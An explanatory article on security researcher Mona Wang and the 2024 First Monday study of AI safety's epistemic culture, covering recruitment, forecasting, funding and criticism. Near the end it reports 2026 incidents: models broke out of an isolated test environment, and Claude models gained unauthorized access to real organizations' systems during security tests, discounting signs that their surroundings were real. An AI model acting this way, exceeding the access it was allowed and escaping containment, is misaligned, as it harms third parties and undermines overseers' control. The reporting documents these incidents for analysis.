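# Mona Wang and the study of AI safety's epistemic culture

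## Mona Wang and the origins of the study

Mona Wang is a computer security researcher who studies internet surveillance and censorship. As a doctoral student at Princeton University, she co-wrote *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a social study of the community that works to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Her co-authors were Shazeda Ahmed, who is the first author, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and Amy Winecoff. First Monday, an online journal about the internet, published the paper in April 2024. The five argue that several overlapping groups that share an interest in doing the most good and protecting humanity's long-term future have merged into one community with its own ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge.

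In February 2026, the computer science bibliography dblp listed nine journal and conference papers under Wang's name. Five deal with network security, tracking or censorship, and only the First Monday paper is about AI safety. Two of the others are interview studies of technology workers, which are the closest precedent in her research for the First Monday paper.

### Career and security research

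Wang studied computer science at Stanford. In an interview with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), she recalled coming across *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* in about 2015. The essay argues that cryptography is political because cryptography determines who can read what data, and this argument stayed with her after Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance. After graduating, she joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as a staff technologist. There she maintained Certbot, a free program that helps website owners turn on encryption, and advised on litigation and policy.

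She then did her doctorate at Princeton under Jonathan Mayer and Prateek Mittal. During her doctorate, she held a fellowship at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, and, according to her Princeton CITP profile, started a reading group on technology and labor. She defended her dissertation in August 2025. By that December she was a postdoctoral researcher at UC Berkeley, according to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association whose congress she spoke at. She was due to join the University of Toronto in 2027 as an assistant professor affiliated with the Citizen Lab.

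Her dissertation concerns data in transit between a phone and a company's servers. The data cross a Wi-Fi network, an internet provider's network and often several others, and anyone who runs or taps one of these can copy them. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard protocol behind "https" addresses, encrypts the data so that copies are unreadable and lets the app check that it has reached the right server. Researchers have publicly found and fixed flaws in TLS for decades. A company that writes its own protocol instead gives up most of that scrutiny.

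Princeton University's *Protecting the Network Traffic of One Billion People* (2025) describes the dissertation's three lines of work. Wang and her colleagues first analyzed the protocol of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. WeChat accounted for 34% of Chinese mobile traffic in 2018, but Citizen Lab's *Should We Chat, Too?* (2024) noted that outsiders had hardly studied its encryption. The protocol was a modified version of TLS, and some of the modifications had weakened it. The team also examined nine vendors' apps for typing Chinese, which send keystrokes over the network. In eight of the nine, an eavesdropper could recover everything the user typed. Citizen Lab's *App Security & Privacy* estimated that up to one billion people were at risk.

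Those projects looked at a few famous apps. To find out how common the problem was, Wang, Knockel and colleagues built software for *WireWatch* (2025) that automatically searches for home-made encryption. The software opens an Android app and operates it roughly as a person would, pressing buttons, accepting confirmation dialogs and backing out of login pages, while recording what the app sends. It then selects as candidates the requests with high entropy, meaning that their bytes look random, as encrypted data should. A further step groups similar requests, and the researchers then worked out by hand how the most popular protocols functioned.

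The team ran 1,699 apps through this process, 882 from the Google Play Store and 817 from the Mi Store, phone maker Xiaomi's app store in mainland China. In her abstract for 39C3's *Protecting the network data of one billion people* (2025), Wang reported that 47.6% of the Mi Store apps used home-made encryption with no standard layer around it, against 3.51% of the Google Play apps. CyberInsider, a security news site, reported that the share rose to 67.2% among apps with more than a billion downloads and fell to 40.8% among those with under 50 million.

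The mistakes were often elementary. As Uren explained in *Chinese Mobile App Encryption is Suspiciously Awful* (2025), some protocols used a fixed key written into the app, so anyone who extracted the key could read every user's traffic. Others generated keys that an attacker could guess by trying the possibilities. Wang counts flaws that exposed data in eight of the nine widely used protocol families the team examined. According to the abstract of a later Real World Crypto talk, *The widespread popularity of insecure proprietary network encryption in the Android ecosystem* (2026), an eavesdropper could decrypt seven just by listening. The counts may differ because attacking the eighth requires interfering with the traffic.

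The team began notifying companies in November 2024. Tencent, iQIYI, Kuaishou and MobTech acknowledged the problems and began fixing them, while Alibaba and Shumei had not replied by the deadline in April 2025. Wang estimates that security improved for up to one billion people, an upper estimate based on the size of the apps' audiences. It is less clear why so many Chinese companies write their own encryption. Wang points to the political and regulatory separation of China's internet from the rest. Uren wonders whether an unknown government directive encourages it, but offers no evidence for one.

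### Research on technology workers

Wang's first interview study, *Weaving Privacy and Power* (Kapoor, Sun and colleagues, 2022), was also about privacy. It examined how people who organize their co-workers protect themselves when the employer controls the computers and the chat software. Wang and Jaźwińska were two of the five authors, who all contributed equally. Between October and December 2021, the team interviewed 29 organizers from 17 workplaces in the United States for 90 to 120 minutes each. All had organized a petition, walkout, union drive or similar action at a non-unionized workplace in the previous five years. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the researchers prepared questions but could follow up on the answers.

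The team made no recordings because an employer might punish anyone it identified. One researcher asked the questions while another typed. The published paper labels each person differently in each section of the results, so that readers cannot combine someone's quotations into a profile.

After 15 interviews, the whole team read the transcripts and discussed the themes they saw. The researchers later turned these themes into a codebook, a list of labels for passages of text, and refined it by applying it to randomly chosen transcripts. They chose not to calculate how often two coders agreed or to report how many interviewees described each experience. They reasoned that this kind of research interprets accounts rather than measuring frequencies, a view many qualitative researchers share. As a result, the paper can show what sorts of things happen to organizers but not how common they are.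 The team also warns against generalizing from its sample, which was young, highly educated and mostly in full-time jobs.

The main finding was that security tools solve only part of the problem. Organizers kept plans from management by using outside channels and limiting access. These measures did little to address quarrels among co-workers, so organizers relied on moderation and building trust.

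*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) widened the question to why technology workers organize at all and what stands in their way. Wang was the third of four authors. The team interviewed 44 worker-organizers from 28 workplaces, recruited through social media, personal referrals, a labor group's chat channel and flyers at a conference. They used a form of grounded theory, building an explanation from the transcripts instead of starting with a hypothesis. Interviewees described layoffs, unequal treatment of contractors and unions that dissolved when their companies were sold. Some wanted a say over military and other uses of what they built.

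The authors interpreted all this using the "Californian Ideology", a 1990s label for Silicon Valley's mixture of individualism and faith in markets. In their reading, that outlook discourages organizing because it leads workers to see success or dismissal as a personal matter. Three of the four had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and the authors did not present themselves as neutral. They withheld some results that employers could have used against unions.

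So Wang had experience studying how a movement recruits people and holds together, both when she joined the AI safety project and when she later returned from it. She and her co-authors were close to the movement they described in the labor papers, but Ahmed, at least, has publicly criticized the movement that the AI safety study concerns.

### The ideas behind the study

*Effective altruism* is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and directs money and careers to them. Its supporters fund work on global health, animal welfare and AI. Ahmed described one of the movement's practices, "earning to give", in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. It means taking a highly paid job to donate part of the salary. Another practice is to compare problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. A problem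 can rank high partly because few people work on it, and this was long an argument for choosing a career in AI safety.

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually argue that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and if their lives count as much as present ones, even a small change in their prospects matters a great deal. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. Such a loss could occur even if people survive, for instance under a tyranny that never ends.

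These ideas fit together, but they are separate claims. Someone who accepts longtermism and believes that AI could cause extinction has a strong reason to rank AI among the most important causes. But a person can fear that AI will kill people now living without holding any view about the distant future, and many effective altruists work on present poverty. A study therefore has to show whether the people who hold these ideas form one community.

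*AI safety*, in general use, is the field that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. One part of it, *AI alignment*, tries to make AI systems act on intended goals or values. *AI ethics* usually means research and advocacy on documented present-day harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Researchers dispute where the border between safety and ethics lies. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, although that definition conflicts with how many people in the field talk. It would include work on biased hiring software, for example. Ahmed, Wang and their colleagues use the name more narrowly, for a particular community that grew up from the early 2000s around effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk. Their claims about "AI safety" therefore do not automatically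 apply to everyone who tries to make AI safer.

The study's title borrows *epistemic culture* from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who used it for the practices, tools and social arrangements by which a field makes and accepts knowledge. Her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures* compared particle physics, where hundreds of people may share one experiment, with molecular biology, where small laboratories work at the bench. The two fields have different ways of deciding what counts as a result. Applying the concept to AI safety means studying how people in the field come to believe something and whom they trust, without deciding whether the belief is true.

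An *epistemic community* is a network of people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. Political scientists often use the term for expert groups that advise governments, so it suits a paper about influence on policy. *Field-building*, the other term in the title, is deliberate work to enlarge a research field through funding, training, recruitment and career advice.

### From Princeton to First Monday

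The project began at Princeton in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, a large new source of money for the field, was making grants to longtermist projects. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a prominent effective altruist, was financing the fund. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) on the Tech Policy Press podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that she had noticed a close-knit community around these ideas as a graduate student at Berkeley. She thought the money could bring it into the mainstream. Some grants paid for computer science professors to take time off teaching, and she wanted to know how people outside the community encountered it.

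The fund collapsed in November 2022, along with Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. Ahmed recalled asking her co-authors why the work would still matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. She answered that it would show how enthusiasm about AI spreads and gets people to build careers on it. The community did not dissolve, and the focus of the study shifted from a funding boom to how the field sustains itself.

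Ahmed had earned her doctorate at Berkeley's School of Information and done fieldwork in Beijing on China's social credit system. Jaźwińska had already worked with Wang on the 2022 study of labor organizers. The other two members of the group, Ahlawat and Winecoff, were also Ahmed's colleagues at the Princeton center. Princeton CITP's announcement of a seminar by Ahmed shows that the five were working on two projects at once, one on AI safety's epistemic culture and one on what people in AI alignment do in their daily work. The announcement already contains the main argument of the First Monday paper, almost word for word.

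In November 2023 the group posted *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* on the preprint site SSRN. First Monday published the final version on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf put together as editors. Burrell told Hendrix that she had asked around for papers about power in AI that had not found a publisher. The contributors helped review one another's work, and Metcalf described the aim as "supportive" peer review. He said earlier reviewers had objected that some of the papers were too negative or too general about the people they described.

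That history affects how much publication counts in the paper's favor. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications will print. If they are right, a separate venue was a reasonable remedy. It also meant that some of the paper's reviewers were fellow contributors to an issue with a shared critical theme. They were less likely than a skeptical outsider to press for counterexamples, so the paper has to be judged on its evidence.

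No statement by Wang herself on AI safety has turned up, nor any record of which of the five did what in the paper.

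## What the study examined and found

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how members of the AI safety community develop and maintain it "through social, intellectual, and organizational practices". The authors count effective altruism, longtermism, existential risk and artificial general intelligence (AGI) among the ideas that drew these people together. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

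The authors argue that the merged community keeps going because recruiting and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A reading group, for instance, brings in new people and teaches them which books to take seriously. If this is right, it is hard to judge the field's research without knowing something about its recruitment.

### Method

The study describes the community rather than measuring it. The authors call their work an analysis of the community's "landscape" and concentrate on four activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed said on Overthink that they began with the FTX Future Fund when working out who does AI safety research, and that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, was another early subject. She told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had seen people on the forums suggest leaving out or playing down a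 project's connection to effective altruism.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of practice for the field, calls the study an ethnography. An ethnography usually involves long observation of people in their own surroundings, but in their introduction the study's authors promise something more modest, an "initial landscape" for others to build on. Ahmed has also interviewed people in the field, but some or all of those interviews may belong to the group's other project, on alignment researchers.

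Because the Future Fund supported longtermist projects, starting from its grants leads to the part of AI safety with the closest ties to longtermism. Researchers who worked on safe AI without that money, or without those beliefs, are easier to miss. This starting point therefore somewhat favors the conclusion that the groups have merged.

### Forums and career advice

The paper opens with an imagined computer science student at an American research university who worries about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that a machine smarter than people could wipe them out without malice, by pursuing a badly chosen goal. Ahmed lists two more books that recruits tend to read, William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. She and her colleagues noticed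 that many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some philosophy or physics.

Next the student finds web forums where people debate how AI will shape the future, and decides to make a career of reducing the risks from AI. The 80,000 Hours job board lets visitors search by the problem they want to work on, so a student who has just accepted the argument can act on it the same evening. According to Ahmed, the jobs it has presented as ways to prevent an AI catastrophe include positions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the UK government. The listings probably also make the argument more believable, since well-known employers appear to be paying people to work on the problem.

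There is some evidence that real people follow this path. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports surveys by Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field until recently called Open Philanthropy. The funder asked people to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. In 2023, 60% named at least one program or organization that its team was funding, and 25% named university groups. However, the respondents were employees of AI companies, staff of key organizations and early-career people who seemed promising. The surveys leave out students who attended a few meetings and lost interest, so they cannot show how often a club changes a career.

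Effective altruism clubs are still recruiting students. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students talked about their career plans.

Some people inside the movement share the study's concern about how newcomers form their beliefs. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the clubs, retreats and workshops that multiplied in 2022 and 2023. It warns that organizers who want more people working on the problem have an incentive to worry less about whether their arguments are sound. Many of the organizers are not experts in AI safety or machine learning. The post doesn't measure the problem, but it comes from someone with no obvious reason to make the field look bad.

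Friendship matters too. Ahmed recalls meeting people in effective altruism T-shirts and the like who told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. She thinks many want a place where they can raise these subjects without stigma and others take the subjects seriously.

### Forecasting and research papers

AI forecasting means estimating when AI will reach some level of ability, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A forecast can affect recruitment because it sets a deadline. Someone who expects AGI in three to five years has a reason to change careers now instead of finishing a long degree first. Forecasts also spread easily because a journalist or senator can repeat a probability in a sentence, while an argument about machine goals takes pages to explain. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his forums on AI, went around the room asking for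 each guest's "p(doom)", the probability they gave to disaster from AI.

Ahmed points to polling organizations that do something similar with public opinion. They produce figures on how many people believe AI will kill everyone, which then reach the media and policymakers. Such polls measure fear of AI and have little bearing on whether the fear is justified.

Forecasting, however, exposes a community to embarrassment in a way essays do not. Ahmed says she is curious what people with timelines of three to five years will say when the time is up. That test works for predictions about what AI will be able to do by a given year, but it works badly for extinction, because a 10% forecast is compatible with the world surviving and nobody would be around to score the forecast if it didn't. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* describes a related problem for donors, who get little useful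 feedback on which strategies work if the harms lie in the future. In these conditions, people naturally rely on the judgment of those they trust. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* credits the study with noting the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

By this stage the imagined student works at a technology company that builds large language models, and in their spare time reads papers on the same forums about how to make such models safer. Ahmed told Overthink that members post research there without peer review and quickly build on one another's work because the problem feels urgent to them. Newcomers can join in easily because they need neither a doctorate nor a journal's approval. A journal editor would pick two or three specialists to look for mistakes before publication. On a forum, whoever reads the work after it is posted judges whether it is credible,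 and these readers may be excellent critics but are likely to have read the same books.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who built their own system escaped some of academia's baggage but may have lost some of its strengths. Computer scientists of all kinds circulate papers before review, so speed alone does not set AI safety apart. The study's argument depends on forum approval often replacing outside review rather than preceding it. Ahmed's remarks suggest that it does, though they do not indicate how often.

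Ahmed sees value in some AI safety research, such as watermarking, which places a hidden signal in a model's output so that others can tell a machine wrote it. She calls this a bounded technical fix that makes sense. She objects mainly to the story around such work, in which a few people will go down in history for securing a utopia.

### Prize competitions and the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund ran a very large prize competition that was also an exercise in forecasting. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. Entrants could also win by informing a panel of "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, selected by the company Good Judgment. The competition opened in September 2022 and was due to close on 23 December. After the fund collapsed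 in November, Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

A sum like $1.5 million can attract an economist or computer scientist who has never opened one of the forums. Inviting disagreement also brings credibility, because a funder that pays its critics can fairly say it has tested its views. The first reason Beckstead gave for the prizes was to expose the fund's assumptions. The contest therefore fits poorly with any account of the community as closed to outsiders. But the funder chose the question and the terms of winning, and someone who thought extinction was the wrong thing to worry about could enter only by arguing about the fund's assumptions. The best test of such a contest would be whether the winning entries changed where the money went.

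After the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy announced its own competition for 2023 so that entrants' work would not go to waste. It had a smaller prize pot, different judges and revised rules for winning. The stated aim was to find considerations that could change the organization's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The competition received 135 submissions, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

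Besides the Future Fund's prizes, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists organizations, research, media, individuals and projects among the recipients of its money. The authors argue that many of these grants enlarged the effective altruist and longtermist communities and increased their influence on outsiders. Some recipients were outsiders themselves. Ahmed says the professors who took time off teaching saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

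That is her reading of their motives, but it is plausible, because academics apply to many funders and rarely investigate each one's philosophy. It also complicates the study's argument, since a professor who never noticed the ideology is poor evidence of a community with shared values. The grant may have changed the professor's work but not their beliefs, and counting grant recipients as members makes the community look larger than it is.

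The community survived the fund's collapse partly because it had other donors. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* notes that Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, had made AI safety a priority in 2016. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how that happened. The organization held informal conversations, which it called a "shallow investigation", with researchers and investors who had already warned about AI. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky credited an open letter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with changing his mind. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had thought harder about the issues than Bostrom or the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group focused on AI risk.

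The book that recruits the imagined student also helped persuade the field's most important donor, who then treated its author as one of the leading authorities. This is probably the clearest case of the process the study describes. Relying on the author was not necessarily a mistake, since few others may have been studying the question.

The field was also lucky that OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and Ahmed says many skeptics on the fringes of the community suddenly became worried. She also mentions members' unpaid labor and about $20 million in National Science Foundation grants, which brought the work into ordinary universities. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, governments provided more of the field's money than philanthropists did from about 2023 onward.

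### Influence and criticism

At the end of the story, the student realizes that the same community is shaping how companies, universities, journalists and policymakers think about AI. The authors say the community continues to have a say in the debate because its members work across the technology industry, academia and policy organizations. Jacob Metcalf, one of the special issue's editors, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, which place people in the offices of American lawmakers. Ahmed also thinks the community coordinates its efforts, and hopes to convince people who doubt it.

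How much this changes policy is less certain. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) cites a bipartisan Senate roadmap's section on guarding against AI risks as a sign of the community's political relevance. But a senator who had never heard of longtermism could have developed similar worries after trying ChatGPT, and Ahmed herself calls ChatGPT's release the main thing that happened. To separate the community's influence from ChatGPT's, a researcher would have to trace a particular proposal from a forum or think tank, through a named adviser, into the text of a law.

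The authors also review public criticism of the field, much of which sets AI safety against AI ethics, and conclude that the community has kept its influence despite this criticism. Ahmed has named two critics who shaped her view of effective altruism. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015) that the movement lets people feel they are contributing to radical change while they maintain the status quo. Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student, distinguishes a "public" effective altruism of widely acceptable causes, such as animal welfare, from a "core" of more contestable beliefs about AI and the far future. Gleiberman argues that the public causes attract people to the movement, which then introduces them to the core ideas.

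The forum posts about hiding links to effective altruism fit that account, but the recent campus clubs fit it less well. 34th Street Magazine introduces the students it covers as effective altruists determined to rescue humanity from AI, so the supposedly hidden belief is public. Gleiberman's distinction may describe the years when AI risk sounded eccentric better than the present.

### What the design can establish

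The authors study the AI safety community in depth and say that they will not explore parallel communities in any detail. This suits their question about how the practices work and fit together, but it means they cannot show that the practices are unusual. Most academic fields also have a set of books everyone reads, a few dominant funders, and professors who steer good students toward their own subject.

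An outsider who applied the study's method to its authors' own circle would also find personal networks, shared values and review by like-minded people. The special issue in which the paper appeared is an example. Burrell, its other editor, placed herself in a community that studies AI through social science, perhaps the "AI ethics community", and a conference had rejected one of her papers. Metcalf had the contributors review one another on the grounds that even interdisciplinary computing venues discourage harsh criticism of their own community. AI safety researchers could similarly say that they publish on their own forums because existing reviewers did not take the subject seriously.

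*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* examines effective altruist funding for AI safety and cultured meat, which is meat grown from animal cells. In both cases the funders relied mainly on entrepreneurial intuition to decide what was urgent, so this seems to be a habit of the funders rather than something particular to AI safety. A similar comparison with AI ethics or climate research would show which of the study's four activities are distinctive to the AI safety community.

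Ahmed says that most of the people she has interviewed are very earnest, that not all of them call themselves effective altruists or believe in longtermism, and that the community is deeply divided over regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the "clearly-defined shared values" that the authors expect of an epistemic community. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that many people with different beliefs depend on the same funders, forums and career routes.

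Finally, the authors argue that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating its claims about AI. They are partly right. If a thousand people fear AI because they read the same three books in similar clubs, their agreement adds little to the books' case, but that case may still be sound. A student might encounter it only because a donor paid for a reading group, just as another might learn about climate change only because a foundation paid for a summer school. Some critics confuse how people came to believe in the danger with whether it is real. Ahmed says the study partly inspired a Washington Post article on AI safety at elite universities, and *Big bang, low bar* objects that the article dismisses the danger as "purely hypothetical" and quotes critics who liken the belief to religion. Whether AI could cause human extinction depends on what the systems can do and how well people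 can control them, which can't be determined by describing the people who worry about it.

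## How the authors argued from the study and how others responded

The First Monday paper describes how a community produces and spreads its claims, and its argument doesn't require those claims to be false. Ahmed has gone further in interviews. In 2024 she argued that the field's urgency is manufactured, that its speculative risks distract policymakers from problems they could solve, and that some members play down their ties to effective altruism. In 2026 she also expressed concern about who pays for journalism on AI. The paper's argument doesn't depend on these views, though her co-authors may share some of them.

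Hendrix interviewed Ahmed alongside Metcalf and Émile Torres, an ethics researcher who once belonged to the movement and now opposes it. Torres called the community's vision of the future a kind of tyranny, and Metcalf called it in some ways anti-human. A listener could mistake these opinions for findings of the study.

### Ahmed's claims about policy and the press

Ahmed told Hendrix that "giving into the manufactured urgency of AI safety" seemed to be leading policymakers to write rules that might change nothing. Using bioweapons as her example, she argued that instructions for making them have been online since the internet began, and on Overthink she added that a would-be attacker still needs a laboratory and reagents. If no attack ever comes, governments will have spent time and money preventing something that might never have happened anyway. Meanwhile, they keep putting off work on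 problems for which people have already proposed testable solutions.

If an attack never comes, that is weak evidence that the precautions were wasted, since successful precautions would have the same result. Her point about testing is better. A city can restrict face recognition and compare wrongful arrests before and after, but nobody can run that experiment on extinction. But relying on such tests favors problems that are easy to measure, which may not be the ones that matter most.

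"Manufactured" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people worked to spread a sense of urgency, which the study's account of clubs, job boards and forecasts supports. It could also mean that they had no good reason to feel that urgency, and the study has no evidence on this.

The claim that speculative risks crowd out tractable ones assumes that political attention is roughly fixed. Ahmed offers little support for it beyond the fact that policymakers are busy. Many people in AI safety have made the same assumption. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, the community has long worried that everyday concerns about AI would push existential risk out of legislation. The commentator Anton Leicht still worries about this. By contrast, Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks that fears about jobs and surveillance could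 lead the public to take the larger dangers seriously too.

Ahmed's argument about disclosure is stronger. When she first presented the paper at Princeton, a scholar in the audience, Molly Crockett, asked whether the community had a culture of declaring its funding, as people expect of research paid for by tobacco companies. Ahmed answered that it had the "hard opposite", and cited forum posts that advised leaving out a project's link to effective altruism. A few posts show that some people gave this advice, but not how many followed it. Projects may also have kept quiet simply to avoid hostility, since a former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". Whatever the motive, readers don't learn who paid for the work, so the case for disclosure holds even if nobody acted in bad faith.

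In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that philanthropic money places fellows in major newsrooms and that some of them arrive already holding the field's views. She raises the question of whether they are "laundering that ideology through major media". Answering it would require comparing the fellows' articles with those of their colleagues. By contrast, one reader of Transformer cites a similar program, the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists, as a sign that AI safety is opening up to outsiders.

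Ahmed also points out that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She worries that readers will mistake their views for expert consensus, and says that Jaźwińska increasingly considers the list a distortion. But TIME is ranking influence, and the AI safety community is influential according to the study, so a fifth might be about right.

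Ahmed is less dismissive than these claims suggest. On Overthink, she praised watermarking as a useful, limited fix. She also agreed with a friend who thinks that "things can get really weird really soon" and didn't want to discard everything the community works on. She would like to ask the field's leading figures, in public, what we stand to lose if they are wrong. That's a good question, and people who dismiss the field should have to say what we stand to lose if their dismissal is wrong.

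### The charge of speculation

On the same podcast, Ahmed asked about three-to-five-year forecasts. Counted from 2024, these run out between 2027 and 2029, so as of December 2026 it is too early to know whether anyone will offer the "new excuse" she wondered about. There is already evidence, though, on how fast AI has been improving.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon". METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes people rather than the model. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, as 4 hours and 50 minutes.

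In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and it estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but no reasonable adjustment would make the increase small.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's tasks are in software engineering, but that people share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. It also quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described the benchmark as "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. That is very close to the recruiting role that the First Monday paper attributes to forecasts. Transformer also reports that METR has hired people from organizations with ties to effective altruism,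 including Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, so a skeptic may want someone else to repeat its measurements. Someone could do that, but no one could do the same for an estimated 10% chance of doom.

So far, the people who expected rapid progress have been right, and "hype" is no longer a good description of what they expected. However, the time horizon measures what models can do, not how safe they are, so it does not weaken Ahmed's complaint that the field struggles to point to measurable signs of having made AI safer.

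Incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 provided a different kind of evidence. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and a wider search of 481 million found no others.

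Anthropic explained in its September assessment that Claude was told during the tests that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

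The break-ins weaken the charge of speculation because they happened to real organizations and nobody had ordered them. The models did damage while trying to complete an assignment, which is a very small example of what Bostrom argued could happen. Ahmed had also said that people who call for a halt to AI are adding to the hype. She cited the computer scientist Deborah Raji's "fallacy of functionality", the mistake of assuming that a technology works as well as its makers claim. The break-ins weaken this objection too, because a model that can break into a company's network works well enough to worry about.

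Yet a person set up the network wrongly, and the remedy for that is ordinary engineering. Ahmed reports that computer scientists critical of AI safety recommend the kind of systems engineering that keeps planes safe rather than abstract work on alignment. They could fairly cite the incidents as support. It seems sensible to want both better isolation and a model that acts on signs that it is no longer in a simulation, since either would have prevented the break-ins.

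None of this shows that AI could cause human extinction. Getting from four break-ins to a permanent loss of control still requires an argument about what much more capable models would do and whether people could stop them, and that argument remains speculative. The details also come mainly from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an outside investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to more transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

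### Responses from AI safety researchers

The community has barely responded to the study in public. A link to the paper on one of its forums drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't find the main point, the poster replied that someone else had written the paper, and the other comment was about formatting. No fuller reply has turned up, so it is unclear whether members agreed with the paper, disagreed with it or didn't read it.

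People in AI safety were criticizing their own community at about the same time. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which came out a month after the paper, asked experts in the field a standard list of questions. Transformer reports that when the 17 participants named the community's big mistakes, their main complaints were overly theoretical argument and insularity. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders would find it hard to trust the community's stated motives when its behavior had much the same results as deliberate power-seeking. METR's Daniel Filan asked people to imagine that climate campaigners had founded the three biggest oil companies. These criticisms are at least as harsh as the study's, and the people making them take the danger of AI seriously.

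Celia Ford's article on insularity, published in Transformer in December 2025, is the fullest account of the problem, but it doesn't mention the study. Ford fairly presents the researchers' reasons for leaving academia, and several are good. Until recently most academics considered AI safety "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how models work internally, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion. Universities also couldn't afford the equipment, since training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips. AI companies could, but they controlled what their staff published. One former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff who searched papers for anything unflattering.

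Speed is another reason for not publishing in the usual places. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers passing the job to ChatGPT. Other reasons are less impressive. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked people outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, some said they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper.

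The problems Ford describes are mostly predictable. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods. Funders and researchers often share offices and friends, and sometimes partners, so a popular idea may go unchallenged. To join the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, a writer has to win "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. This requirement is a good example of the reliance on trust that others have found in the First Monday paper.

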